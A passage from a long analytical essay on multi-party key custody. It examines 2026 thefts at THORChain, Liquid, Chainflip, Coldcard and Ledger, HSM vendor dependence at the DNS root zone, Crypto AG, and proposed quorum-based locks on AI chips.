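THORChain lets people swap coins held on different blockchains. It keeps the coins in vaults, and groups of operators called validators jointly sign the payments from each vault. For bitcoin, ether and most other coins, it used GG20, the threshold ECDSA protocol in which signers multiply secrets using encrypted numbers. According to THORChain, a vault with 18 validators needs 12 of them to sign. Anyone who puts up a deposit worth hundreds of thousands of dollars can become a validator, so the system has to be designed for some of them being dishonest.

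On 13 May a new validator joined, and the network assigned it at random to one of five vaults. Over about two and a half days it caused 864 signing attempts to fail, about one every four minutes. Failed attempts are common because validators often drop offline, and THORChain charges a small penalty for each, which this operator paid. On 15 May the operator used the vault's complete key to empty it alone.

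Each attempt had leaked a little of the other validators' shares. The thief exploited three gaps in how THORChain's software implemented the proofs and checks that GG20 requires of its signers, without breaking the encryption itself. The software never fully checked the structure of a validator's encryption key. A validator could pass one of the proofs with a number other than the one it had encrypted. The random numbers meant to hide a secret came from too small a range. Closing any one of these gaps would have prevented the theft.

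### Fixes that THORChain had not installed

In 2023, researchers disclosed two attacks, BitForge and TSSHOCK, that exploited gaps of this kind in implementations of GG20 and its predecessor GG18. Rekt's *THORChain* explains that either attack let a single corrupt signer extract the whole key without interrupting the signing. Binance closed two of the three gaps in its public code library in August 2023 and the third in 2024, but THORChain kept using an older copy of the library. Taylor Monahan estimated that the copy was about three years behind.

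THORChain says its team rechecked the published attacks in late 2025 and found that they did not apply to its version. This had some basis, because a malformed encryption key alone gave an attacker only about a one in 131,000 chance of learning anything useful from each signing session. Over 864 sessions, that is less than a 1% chance of obtaining even one fragment. The other two gaps made success certain, and nobody had published that combination. THORChain therefore calls the attack a zero-day, meaning one that defenders had no time to prepare for.

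The label accurately describes the combination of flaws but understates THORChain's responsibility, because THORChain could have installed the fixes without knowing how an attacker might combine the flaws. GG20's security proof does not apply to a program that skips some of the protocol's checks, and the lack of a published attack is weak evidence that such a program is safe.

THORChain's reasons for delaying repairs to GG20 were understandable. Changes to cryptographic code need expensive review, and THORChain was planning to replace GG20. In November 2025 it hired Silence Labs to adapt the DKLs protocol, with delivery due in the first half of 2026. But GG20 still secured the funds in the meantime, and the planned replacement made repairing GG20 seem less urgent.

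### Liquid: eleven signatures for counterfeit coins

Liquid is a network that Blockstream developed for private bitcoin payments. Users lock bitcoin in a shared wallet and receive the same amount of a token called L-BTC, which they destroy to get their bitcoin back. Fifteen members of the Liquid Federation, the group of companies behind the network, each run a signing machine, and any 11 of their signatures release bitcoin from the wallet. This is an ordinary multisignature, so the flaws of threshold ECDSA do not affect it.

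Before signing, each machine checks that the user has destroyed enough L-BTC and that the bitcoin is going to an approved address (Narula, 2026, *liquid hack*). On 6 September, a withdrawal of 3,996 bitcoin, more than nine-tenths of the wallet's contents, passed both checks. The L-BTC destroyed for it was counterfeit, which the machines could not detect.

Liquid hides the amount of each payment, and its software checks that the hidden amounts balance. Narula gives the example of someone who spends 10 coins and creates two new amounts, −4,000 and 4,010. These add up to 10, so the payment balances, but the owner can discard the negative amount and end up with 4,000 extra coins. To prevent this, every payment must include a range proof, which shows that no hidden amount is negative. Checking these proofs is slow, so each machine keeps a record, or cache, of the ones it has already accepted.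 A bug in that cache allowed someone to pass off an invalid proof as one the machine had checked before.

Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted remembered checks, and the one used at Liquid was for a different payment. Narula points out that mathematically verifying the cryptographic code would not have caught the error, which was in the ordinary bookkeeping around it.

The withdrawal went through SideSwap, a federation member that processes withdrawals for people without their own approved address. According to Bitquery's *Liquid Network hack*, the federation paid 35 minutes after the counterfeit tokens appeared. Protos' *How 4,000 BTC walked out of Blockstream’s Liquid Network* reports that each of the payment's 83 parts carried exactly 11 valid signatures.

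Mempool.space, a member of the federation, ran a copy of the Liquid software that rejected the block of transactions containing the counterfeit tokens, while Blockstream's copy accepted it. Mempool.space also publishes a running audit of the federation's wallet, which listed the payment as "unauthorized". Neither the rejection nor the audit prevented the payment, because the federation needed only 11 signatures and the audit could not stop a payment.

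It is unclear why the two copies differed. Narula understood that older versions of the Elements software did not have the bug. Bitquery instead reports that the version in general use dated from April and that developers had added a partial fix to the public code on 2 September, four days before the theft. If Bitquery is right, anyone reading the code could have seen which part needed repair before the operators installed a new version.

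### What happened to the bitcoin

The attackers left a note in a Bitcoin transaction calling themselves "whitehats", hackers who look for flaws so that others can fix them. They returned 3,400 bitcoin on 7 September, after Blockstream told them it had patched the affected machines, and kept about 598.5, then worth $48 million. Two days later they demanded a 10% reward from Blockstream's own money and threatened to leave token holders with a 15% loss.

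Blockstream refused. According to The Block's *Liquid Network restores full bitcoin backing following $320 million exploit* (2026), it covered the shortfall itself with deposits of 50, 300 and 250 bitcoin, and the federation announced on 3 November that bitcoin again backed every token. Users had been unable to make any payments on Liquid for about three days, and direct withdrawals remained restricted for weeks.

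CoinTurk's *Liquid saldırganları 82 gün sonra 10 BTC’yi CoinJoin’a taşıdı* reports that on 28 November the attackers moved the remaining bitcoin and put 10 BTC of it through transactions that mix many people's coins to hide where each one goes. This is hard to reconcile with how they described themselves.

### Chainflip: a signature outside the sequence

Chainflip also swaps coins between blockchains. Its 150 validators each hold a share of the signing key, and 100 of them must take part in each signature. The network replaces the key every three days. On 21 November somebody took 122.86 bitcoin from Chainflip's Bitcoin vault and, about half an hour later, $4.86 million in ether and digital dollars from its Ethereum vault.

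The thief's Ethereum withdrawal carried a valid signature. Every withdrawal has a serial number, normally one higher than the last, which prevents anyone from replaying an old payment. The latest numbers were around 315,000, but the thief's had 39 digits. Bitquery found that the thief's signature was the only one of 299,677 since 2023 to break the sequence, according to The Block. The signature therefore probably did not come from Chainflip's normal signing process.

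Chainflip told the thief in a public message that it had found and fixed the vulnerability, but did not describe it. The Block reports that Chainflip had also identified the server the thief used to register a validator account. A validator is entitled to only one of the 150 shares. Breaking into 99 others in the two and a half days since the last key change would have been very hard, so a flaw in software that the validators shared is a much more likely explanation.

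### How many holders an attacker has to defeat

The strength of an m-of-n rule depends on how many separate things must go wrong before an attacker has a quorum, which may be fewer than m. At Liquid, one fault in Elements was enough. Narula writes that a federation of 10,000 or even 100,000 signers would not have been meaningfully safer. Against this kind of fault, the federation was effectively a single holder, because the common cause accounted for nearly all the risk, as in the arithmetic on lost and stolen keys.

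Adding validators to a THORChain vault made theft more likely, because any one member who knew about the flaw could exploit it, even though the vault's rule required 12 of 18 members to act together. If each validator has an independent 1% chance of being malicious, a group of 18 has a 17% chance of including at least one malicious member, and a group of 150 has a 78% chance.

Separate operators are still worth having, because bribery, burglary and court orders usually affect one company at a time. But when they all run the same software, its developer is in effect another key holder, whose mistake can defeat the whole quorum. Blockstream, which largely maintains Elements, paid for the loss at Liquid even though the signing machines of 11 companies had approved the withdrawal. Narula asks who would be liable in such a case. The signatures do not help determine this, because every machine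 followed its instructions correctly.

Shared software also means an attacker has to find a flaw only once, often in public code. Yellow's *Ledger CTO Flags MPC Risk After THORChain's $10.8M Vault Hit* quotes Charles Guillemet's warning that AI tools may be making such flaws easier to find. THORChain's experience gives this only limited support. Its team knew exactly where to look when it tried to reproduce the theft with the most advanced AI models, but it still needed two cryptographers working around the clock. AI had also weakened THORChain's defences. On 31 March, six weeks before the theft, THORChain suspended its rewards for reporting flaws because poor AI-generated reports were taking up too much staff time.

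### Giving the holders different software

If holders run several independently written programs, a flaw in one does not affect everyone. A flaw that makes a program approve something false cannot produce a quorum by itself if fewer than m holders run that program. A flaw that makes a program crash cannot stop the group if no more than n − m holders run it.

For Liquid's 11-of-15 rule, these limits are ten and four. If eight companies ran one program and seven ran another, counterfeit coins accepted by only one program could not be withdrawn, but a crash in either would stop all withdrawals. Meeting both limits would take four programs, each on no more than four machines. Chainflip's 100-of-150 rule would need only three programs, each run by 50 validators.

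Each program needs its own developers and audits, and THORChain struggled to keep even one library up to date. The programs must also agree exactly on which transactions are valid, or the network will split over harmless differences. They may still fail together, since programmers working from the same specification may misread it in the same way.

The expense is easier to justify when each approval matters a great deal and delays are tolerable. If eight of Liquid's signing machines had rejected the counterfeit tokens, withdrawals would have stopped until engineers found out why, but Liquid stopped for more than two days anyway, after the money was gone.

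A cheaper option is to stagger updates, with some holders installing a new version immediately and others waiting a few weeks. Early adopters are then protected from any flaw the new version fixes, while the others avoid any flaw it introduces. A thief who ran one validator in an 18-member THORChain vault needed the shares of 11 others. If seven of the remaining 17 had installed the fixes, only ten would have been vulnerable, one too few for the theft. This assumes that an updated validator would have leaked nothing and that the two versions could still sign together.

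THORChain is considering vaults that need signatures from two keys based on different cryptography. This could help, since the thief could not take THORChain's coins on Solana, where it used another signature scheme. Suppose each scheme has an independent 2% chance per year of a flaw that lets someone steal the key. The chance of both failing this way in a year is 0.04%. But if each also has an independent 2% chance per year of a fault that prevents signing, the chance of the vault getting stuck is nearly 4%. Two keys would not have prevented Liquid's problem, because validators who believe that counterfeit coins are genuine will sign with both.

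### What automatic halts can stop

THORChain had two automatic defences. Before signing a payment, a validator calculates its effect on the vault's balance and refuses to sign if the payment would leave the vault short. Validators also keep comparing the network's records with the actual balances on each blockchain. If more than 66% of them report a shortfall of over 1%, trading on that blockchain stops automatically.

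Neither defence prevented the loss. The thief had the complete key and could sign without the validators, so the validators had no request to refuse. Blockworks reports that trading and signing paused within eight minutes, and THORChain reports that automatic halts covered six blockchains within 52 minutes, but the money was already gone.

The theft stayed at $10.7 million mainly because the other four vaults had separate keys. To attack another vault, the thief would have needed another validator and another deposit. The halts may have helped prevent a second attempt, since operators also stopped validators from joining or leaving.

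One validator was responsible for a very large share of the failed signatures before the theft, which was a better warning. THORChain now plans to monitor failures by validator and is considering letting new validators guard only small vaults at first. An operator with a bad internet connection might lose its place under stricter rules, and a thief with several validators could spread the failures among them.

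Halts and limits work better when the key is still intact, as it was at Liquid. Its wallet routinely paid out a bitcoin or two at a time. If the signing machines had been limited to paying out 100 bitcoin a day, the attackers would have received at most that much on the first day, and the federation would have had time to notice Mempool.space's warning. The limit would also have made an honest customer with 1,000 bitcoin wait ten days. SideSwap later acknowledged that it should have checked the size, speed and origin of withdrawals, and returned its fee of about 4 bitcoin.

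To protect against a stolen key, a withdrawal limit has to be enforced by the program that releases the money. Chainflip's Ethereum vault is such a program, so it could have capped hourly withdrawals regardless of the signature it received. Another defence is to replace the key quickly, which Chainflip did about an hour and 45 minutes after the Ethereum theft. If the missing bitcoin had triggered an alarm, the validators would have had less than half an hour to replace the key before the thief reached the ether.

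Someone must also be able to call a halt. At THORChain, any validator can pause trading for about an hour, once every three days or so, and each additional validator adds another hour. Three validators can order a longer halt, four can overturn it, and five can reinstate it. On 15 May, 18 to 20 validators combined their pauses. The low threshold is useful in an emergency, but three dishonest validators could disrupt the network until four others overturned the halt.

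A dataset announced in *Legitimate Overrides* covers 705 thefts and other exploits from 2016 to 2026, with losses of $78.81 billion, and 137 emergency interventions that prevented an estimated $2.51 billion in further losses. That is about 3% of the amount lost, which suggests that emergency powers are useful but are usually used too late or do not exist.

The power to freeze a thief's money can also be used to freeze an opponent's. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) cites a survey of 166 blockchains in which 16 could already freeze users' funds and another 19 could add the ability with minor changes. THORChain's one-hour pause reduces the risk of abuse because it expires automatically, and an abuser would need new allies to extend it.

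## Signing devices and vendor software as shared points of trust

Liquid's signing machines all ran one developer's software, and Bybit's executives all relied on one supplier's web page, which had been altered. Key holders can also depend on the same signing device, which is harder to inspect than software or a web page because its maker designs it to prevent access to its internals.

### Replacing the root zone's devices

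Until 2024 the root zone's KSK existed only in the Keyper line of HSMs. ICANN had replaced older units once before, but it stayed with the same vendor and, as it explained at the time, could import the key into the new model. By April 2023 the manufacturer had decided to leave the business without offering a successor, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023). A Keyper does not let its owner move a key into another maker's device. This protects the key from thieves, but it also meant PTI could not change suppliers without changing the key that validating resolvers trust.

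ICANN tested two replacement hardware security modules under ceremony conditions and found both suitable, according to its *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024). It preferred the Thales Luna USB HSM 7 to a Utimaco device because the Luna has a built-in display and makes its backups on a dedicated device.

The new model weakened two controls. The Keyper had met Level 4, the highest level of the American standard FIPS 140, while the Luna was a candidate for Level 3. IANA sees the main difference as active tamper monitoring, in which a device erases its keys if it detects a break-in to its case, even when switched off. This needs constant power, so the battery can become a single point of failure. IANA argues that it would respond to a break-in the same way at either level. That holds once staff know about the break-in, but a device that erases its keys also protects them before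 staff find out.

The smartcards would also change. The Luna uses the same credentials for authorization and for backups, so under ICANN's plan the cards in Culpeper would match those in El Segundo, and three cards from one site would work on the other site's device. Each officer's metal key still opens a box at only one site, so the separation between the two groups of officers depends on the deposit boxes.

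PTI introduced a backup HSM, 3W, in El Segundo on 11 February 2026, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026) includes the script and footage of a separate acceptance test. IANA reports that PTI destroyed HSMs 5W and 6W on 12 August and published a certificate of destruction. PTI must have kept at least one Keyper, because the old key had to sign the root's key list until the switch in October. Destroying a device removes one copy of a key, and the witnesses have to rely on PTI's inventory to account for the others.

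### What witnesses can check about a sealed device

Witnesses can compare the numbers on a device and its bag with earlier records, watch its display and read the commands that staff send it. Afterwards anyone can check its signatures against the public key. This check is unusually informative for the root's RSA signatures, because only one number is a valid signature on a given message under a properly formed key, so the HSM cannot hide information in a valid signature.

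Schnorr signatures give a device that freedom, because each one contains a nonce. The first signature in the FROST example had the nonce 15, the challenge 4 and the response 1. If the device's maker can predict the nonce, it can subtract 15 from the response to get −14, which is 3 modulo 17, and then divide by the challenge. Dividing by 4 modulo 17 is the same as multiplying by 13, so the result is 39, which is 5 modulo 17, the private key. The signature is valid and nobody else notices anything. ECDSA, which the Luna also supports, uses a nonce too, so the root zone's witnesses will lose this assurance if the zone changes to that algorithm.

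Ceremony participants cannot check how the HSM chose the key. IANA publishes the signing laptop's software with its hash, but the ceremony materials do not include the HSM's firmware (its internal software). ICANN planned to generate the new key while Thales, the HSM's vendor, was still waiting for its Level 3 certificate, and called the risk low "given the vendor's reputation".

### Coldcard: a five-year-old bug in key generation

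Coldcard is a bitcoin hardware wallet, a small signing device made by Coinkite. During setup it creates a random seed, from which it derives all its owner's keys. On 30 July 2026 thieves took about 594 bitcoin from some 500 wallets in 25 minutes. After four waves of theft the total was about 1,816 bitcoin, or $116 million, from more than 5,200 addresses, according to TRM Labs' *The Largest Hardware Wallet Exploit of 2026* (2026). *Crypto devices built to foil hackers may have come with spies inside*, an October report by Ghosh, Melin and colleagues (2026), estimates the loss at $130 million. The thieves worked out the keys on their own computers, without touching the devices.

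Block's *Predictable RNG Fallback and 32-Bit Reseed in COLDCARD Firmware* traces the bug to March 2021, when Coinkite moved seed generation to a new software library. Coinkite's own code used the chip's hardware random number generator, and Coinkite had set an option to zero to leave out the generator that came with MicroPython, the programming language it used. The new library halted the build if that option was missing, but accepted zero. The zero made MicroPython use a software generator instead. That generator had the same name as the function the library called, so the build connected the two without an error.

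The software generator starts from the chip's serial number and some timers and follows a fixed rule, so anyone who knows the starting values can repeat its output. Later models also mixed in randomness from separate security chips, but the code kept only four bytes of it, which allows about 4.3 billion possibilities.

The table shows how many seeds an attacker would have to try, and how long this would take at an illustrative million guesses a second. The first estimate assumes the attacker knows the serial number, the timers and what the device had done since starting.

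| Model | Seeds to try, by Block's analysis | Time | Seeds to try, by Coinkite's estimate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mk2 and Mk3 | 1 | None | 2⁴⁰ | 13 days |
| Mk4, Mk5 and Q | Up to 2³² | 72 minutes | 2⁷² | 150 million years |
| Any model, as designed | 2¹²⁸ | 10²⁵ years | 2¹²⁸ | 10²⁵ years |

The risk to owners of newer models therefore depends heavily on how well an attacker can reconstruct the timers. Block says it did not test this on hardware, and Coldcard's *Current Security Status* says there is no complete record of which models the victims used.

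Updating the firmware does not help an existing wallet, because a seed that an affected device created stays weak even if its owner moves it to another brand of device.

### Why a weak key looks normal

Suppose a faulty device in the small Schnorr example can only choose 5 or 12 as its secret. If it chooses 5, the public key is 14 and the signatures are valid, just as they would be if the device had chosen 5 from all 17 numbers. Nobody can tell from the number itself that the device had only two options.

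One of Coldcard's two automatic checks rejected a generator that repeated itself immediately, and the other rejected a seed with too few different byte values. A software generator passes both easily. Coldcard also hashed the output, which made it look evenly spread, but hashing 4.3 billion possible inputs gives at most 4.3 billion different outputs.

Testing many keys can sometimes reveal a weak random generator that testing one key would miss. Block estimates that an Mk3 whose clock starts from the same value each time has only 80,000 possible starting points. Someone who restarted it about 333 times and created a seed after the same steps each time would have at least an even chance of getting the same seed twice. This method would not detect a deliberately rigged generator, because its designer could make the output depend on a secret and never repeat.

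### Open code and reproducible builds

Coldcard's source code was public throughout. Coinkite's *Technical Deep Dive into the Entropy Issue* (2026) says the company's reviews had confirmed that the hardware generator was in the finished program, but not that seed generation used it. A few weeks before the theft, Coinkite had asked a leading AI model to review the code, and the model missed the bug. The company assumes that the thieves found it with AI. Some users later claimed that AI tools had identified the bug in eight minutes and in 20 minutes. Wublock's *Coldcard's Five-Year Vulnerability* says the users ran these tests after the bug was public and that nobody has independently reproduced them.

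A *reproducible build* lets outsiders compile the published source and check that they get the same program the maker distributes. This can expose code that the maker, or an intruder at the maker, added to the program but not to the source. Coldcard introduced reproducible builds with firmware 4.0.0, which Block identifies as the first release with the bug. Anyone who ran the check would have found that the program matched the source, because the bug was in both.

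After the theft, one reviewer rebuilt the corrected firmware and matched every byte of code and data. Another watched a real device create a seed and counted eight reads from the hardware random number generator. The device test would have found the original bug in 2021, but it covers only the device and version tested. Coldcard notes that these checks are not a full audit.

### Adding randomness from people

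New Coldcard seeds combine the device's randomness with at least 65 unpredictably timed key presses, 50 dice rolls or 128 coin flips. Fifty fair dice rolls supply about 129 bits of entropy, so Coinkite does not consider a seed at risk from this bug if its owner added that many rolls in private.

Mixing several sources of randomness gives a result at least as hard to guess as the best source, provided the sources are independent and the mixing discards no randomness. Coldcard's old code met neither condition. It combined two predictable software generators, and on newer models it discarded most of the randomness from the security chips.

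Mixing also fails if a dishonest device contributes last. Suppose the device is programmed to make the secret 5 and the user's dice give 9. The device can report 13 as its random number, because 9 + 13 = 22, which is 5 modulo 17. To prevent this, the device must commit to its number before the user rolls.

The user can then repeat the calculation on another computer, for example with Coldcard's published script. This exposes the seed to that computer, so it is safer to check a practice seed and discard it. However, a malicious device might generate the first few seeds correctly and tamper with later ones.

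### Groups that use one model

Block warns that a multisignature wallet made up only of vulnerable devices is still vulnerable. A Bitcoin multisignature wallet usually hides its public keys until it first spends funds, which reveals all of them. After that, an attacker can test each guess against every key separately. Stealing from a 3-of-5 group of Mk3 owners would therefore take one search of about 2⁴⁰ seeds, instead of the 2¹²⁰ needed if three keys had to be guessed together. To be safe, the group would need at least three strong keys, so that the attacker could find only two.

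Distributed key generation needs only one unpredictable contribution to keep the group's secret unpredictable. In the FROST example, the holders contributed the secrets 2, 9 and 11, which add up to 5 modulo 17. If an attacker can predict the 2 and the 9 but not the 11, the group's secret could still be any of the 17 possible values.

This protection depends on the private channels between the holders. Holder 3 sends the value 7 to holder 1 and the value 3 to holder 2. If weak devices also created the keys that encrypt those messages, the attacker can read both and use the Shamir weights 2 and −1 to get 2 × 7 − 3 = 11. The risk is realistic because Coldcard used the same faulty generator for several of its encryption keys.

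Secret sharing has the same problem. A Shamir share of 8 reveals nothing about the secret only because the dealer could have chosen any slope. If the holder knows that the dealer's device can produce only the slopes 3 and 4, the secret must be 5 or 4.

If a ceremony creates all its keys on the same model of signing device, a flaw in that model could make every key weak, even if the participants follow the script perfectly. The weakness would not be visible in footage of the ceremony.

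### Implants in Ledger wallets

On 9 October 2026 thieves emptied more than 300 wallets belonging to users of Ledger, a French maker of hardware wallets. Outside researchers put the losses at $86 million to $93 million, and White gives the same range in *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets*. Ledger has not verified this range.

Somebody had hidden a small circuit board in the victims' devices. During setup, it recorded the 24-word recovery phrase, which can rebuild the wallet anywhere, and sent it over the mobile phone network. The Block's *Ledger confirms hardware implant in CryptoBilis reseller units as MediaMarkt suspends sales* (2026) reports that Ledger has confirmed this. The implant did not change the security chip, the operating system or any signature.

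Ledger's software has a Genuine Check, which tests whether the security chip is authentic. Help Net Security's *Hidden implant in Ledger hardware wallets linked to $93M theft* (2026) reports that Mark Karpelès, a researcher who took one of the devices apart, says his arrived in intact shrink wrap and passed the check. The chip was genuine, but the device had an implant outside it. A counterfeit Ledger that a researcher bought on a Chinese marketplace earlier that year failed the check, according to FinanceFeeds' *Security Researcher Reveals Counterfeit Ledger Devices Being Sold on Chinese Online Marketplace*.

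Ledger said on 11 October that all confirmed cases involved CryptoBilis, an authorized reseller in Southeast Asia. It has since been reviewing reports of implants in devices from other shops, including a device from Singapore's airport that Karpelès examined. The German chain MediaMarkt suspended sales after a customer reported an implant.

In 2018 Ledger's technology chief said the company's devices were safe to buy from third parties, even on eBay, because of their built-in security, according to Krebs on Security. The same report described the researcher Saleem Rashid's finding that a reseller could load malicious code onto a device before selling it. Rashid (2018) listed such supply-chain attacks among the threats that a hardware wallet must withstand. After a leak of Ledger's customer database in 2020, criminals mailed customers real devices with a USB drive soldered inside, according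 to Grand Idea Studio.

Custody records, such as numbered seals and signed receipts, can show who handled a device after the buyer began keeping track, but not what happened earlier or whether someone opened the box and resealed it with new seals.

Opening a random sample gives better evidence. Suppose a group needs five devices for a 3-of-5 rule, buys ten, and opens five at random. A thief must tamper with at least three to get a quorum. If the thief tampers with exactly three, the chance that all three are among the unopened devices is one in 12, and tampering with more makes discovery more likely. Opening a device can reveal an extra circuit board, but not a change inside a chip. It may also make the device unusable, which is expensive with HSMs.

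### An HSM that gave up its keys

HSMs cost far more than hardware wallets, but outsiders examine them less often. Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana, of Ledger's security team, studied one, assuming that an attacker controlled the server containing it but had no password or card for the device. Ledger's *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019) summarizes their results, which they published the same year.

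Researchers sent a hardware security module (HSM) large numbers of slightly corrupted commands and found about 14 flaws in how it handled memory. One flaw let them run their own code without logging in. They used it to change the HSM's login function so that it accepted them as administrators, then extracted every key. They also bypassed the signature check on firmware updates and installed a backdoor that survived later updates. With the backdoor, they could alter the random number generator to make new keys predictable.

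The attack on the login function matters for any HSM that enforces an m-of-n rule itself, as the root zone's does. Such a device holds the whole key and its program checks for the quorum, so an attacker who controls the program does not need the cards. If the key is split across devices, an attacker who compromises one device gets only the share inside it.

The manufacturer fixed the flaws, and Ledger did not name it. Surdhar (2019), in *Entrust response to SSTIC HSM security vulnerability*, named it as Thales/Gemalto, but he was a security chief at a competitor and was reassuring his own customers. Thales now supplies devices for the root zone, though of a different kind. PTI's laptop is offline and runs published software, which makes the researchers' starting position hard to reach, but an attacker using a backdoor that was present before delivery would not need to reach it.

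### What certification examines

FIPS 140 certification requires a laboratory to test a device against published requirements in 11 areas. These include its interfaces, operator identification, physical protection, handling of keys and random numbers, self-tests and the maker's development process. In ICANN's comparison of the levels, Level 4 adds requirements such as multi-factor authentication and protection against deliberately induced faults.

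This is more scrutiny than most buyers could afford, and it discourages careless design. But the certificate covers a particular model and firmware version. It cannot show that the operator's unit matches the one the laboratory tested, or that the tested version has no undiscovered flaw. When a maker fixes an urgent flaw, the operator may have to choose between certified firmware with the flaw and repaired firmware without a certificate.

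As the Coldcard case showed, a predictable generator can pass its self-tests because its output can look random. To detect the flaw, a laboratory would have to trace the path from the physical source of randomness to the key.

### Crypto AG and the choice of several makers

Certification and custody offer little protection against a maker that deliberately weakens its product. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to about 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company and rigged its machines so that the agencies could read customers' messages, according to TRT World's *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm*. DW reports that the BND left in 1993, but the CIA stayed until the company's liquidation in 2018.

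The Swiss parliament's oversight delegation found in 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind Crypto AG, while the government learned of it only in late 2019 (The Local, 2020). The delegation's report criticises the intelligence service for playing down the affair even then (GPDel, 2020). Customers had chosen a supplier from a neutral country, and an authenticity check would have confirmed that their rigged machines were genuine Crypto AG products. The Soviet Union and China did not buy from the company and were not exposed.

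Using devices from several makers is the best defence against both dishonest manufacturers and accidental flaws, provided that no maker supplies enough devices to meet the threshold. But different brands can share a chip, a software library, a hidden owner or a reseller. For example, CryptoBilis sold Ledger, Trezor and OneKey devices, so a buyer who got all three brands there would still have depended on one reseller. Trezor and OneKey have reported no tampering or losses linked to CryptoBilis.

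Using devices from different makers helps only if a thief needs more than one of the devices. Verisign, which signs the root zone with its own key, also used Keyper HSMs. Wessels (2025) announced in *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update* that Verisign would move to Thales in July 2025. Both of the root's keys now depend on one supplier, but adding a second, equally reliable maker would nearly double the chance that a flaw exposes at least one key, and a thief can forge answers with either.

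To benefit from a second maker, PTI would have to split the KSK itself, keeping shares in different makers' devices and signing with a threshold protocol. Such protocols exist for RSA, and resolvers could verify the result as an ordinary signature. But generating an RSA key jointly is slow and complicated, and the devices would have to support the protocol. ICANN did not include such support among its criteria when it chose the Luna.

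## Proposed joint locks on AI chips and model weights

Several researchers have proposed building a quorum into the chips that train and run AI models, so that the chips work only while multiple parties keep approving. These locks exist only as proposals so far. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that chips are easier to regulate than the other inputs to AI. The most capable models need thousands of them, and some steps in making them depend on a single company. Data-centre AI chips were about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so a rule covering them would leave nearly all other computing unaffected.

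A joint lock could also protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

### One vote for every machine, or a vote on each computation

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described an all-or-nothing lock in his essay *d/acc* (2025). Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets it run only with weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The signatures would not name a device, so the bodies could not authorize one machine without authorizing every other machine in the world.

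Buterin wants the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. He would turn to it only if convinced that legal liability for AI harms was not enough. He chose an all-or-nothing design because governments tend to exempt their own militaries from safety rules, and he thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a disaster. He also sees the nuisance of going online every week as an advantage, since it would discourage anyone from extending the scheme to home computers.

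Sastry and colleagues discuss a more selective version, in which chips start a large computation only after all the parties have signed that particular workload. The parties might be government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. They call the idea speculative and say only extreme scenarios may justify it.

The signers would need very different information in the two schemes. Buterin's three bodies would only have to decide each week whether the world's AI computing should continue. Someone who signs for a single training run has to know what the run is for and how risky it is, but the developer may want to keep those details secret. Without them, the signer is signing blind, as Bybit's executives were. Sastry and colleagues suggest that zero-knowledge proofs might one day confirm facts about a run without disclosing the rest.

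Under Buterin's scheme, the bodies could stop a reckless laboratory only by also stopping everyone else's machines. That makes the power hard to abuse, but also makes a threat to use it less believable.

### How a chip would check a licence

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design. Each AI chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Every block controls some simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as adding numbers or routing data, and works independently of the others:

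1. When the chip powers up, the block's usage allowance is zero and the operation it controls does not run.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip's owner sends to whoever grants licences. Petrie calls this number a nonce, but unlike the nonces in FROST it is not secret.
3. If the authorizer agrees, it signs the number with its private key. The signature is the licence.
4. The block checks the licence against a public key that the manufacturer wired into the silicon. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
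5. Each use of the controlled operation subtracts one from the allowance. At zero, the operation stops until another licence arrives.

The licence therefore runs out without the chip needing a clock. Nobody has to send a smuggled chip an "off" signal, which its new owner could easily block. An old licence does not work again because it covers an old number, provided the block never repeats a number. What happened to Coldcard's random numbers is a reason to doubt that it never will, and Petrie suggests that some blocks should use a counter instead. Each licence would permanently burn one bit of memory, and 2,000 bits would cover five years of daily licences.

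The chip contains no secret, so taking it apart does not help anyone forge a licence. A thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks of about 40,000 transistors each would take up roughly 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Petrie is mainly concerned with a secret project that has a billion dollars and wants to unlock 10,000 chips or more. A government with physical access to the chips would be harder to stop.

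Petrie leaves open who should grant licences, but recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the signing keys, because a thief with the keys could unlock every chip they cover. The number of licences makes this difficult. Petrie's example of a million chips, each with a thousand blocks that need two licences a day, would require two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. Each member of the quorum would need a machine that signs automatically, as Binance's did, and people could only write the rules the machines follow.

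Buterin's three bodies would each make only one signature a week, so they could discuss every one. Because the same signature works on every device, it cannot include a random number from a single device, and the chip needs another way to tell this week's signature from last week's. It could store the number of the latest week it has accepted. But if the chip had no clock, an owner could leave a machine idle for ten weeks, save the signatures, and use them to run it for ten weeks during a pause.

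Petrie's licences avoid this, but each one is for a particular block on a particular chip, so the signers could cut off one company or country and let everyone else continue. Buterin wanted to make that kind of exemption impossible.

### Replacing a signer

A group that uses threshold signatures can issue new shares when its membership changes. But a key wired into a chip stays the same for the life of the chip, so the old shares can still produce valid signatures together. If enough retired officials still had their shares to meet the old threshold, they could keep signing licences for as long as the chips were in service.

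Petrie's blocks also check ECDSA signatures, which are much harder to produce jointly than Schnorr signatures. A simpler block would have every member's public key wired in and would count separate signatures, but the group could not replace a member on chips already in use. Petrie proposes different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a stolen key, and this would also let each new batch carry an up-to-date list of members' keys.

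Destroying every copy of the keys would be worse than stealing them in one respect, because the chips would stop permanently and the IACR's remedy of starting again with new keys would not work. Petrie therefore wants encrypted backups in several places, which the quorum would also have to guard.

### Who controls the updates

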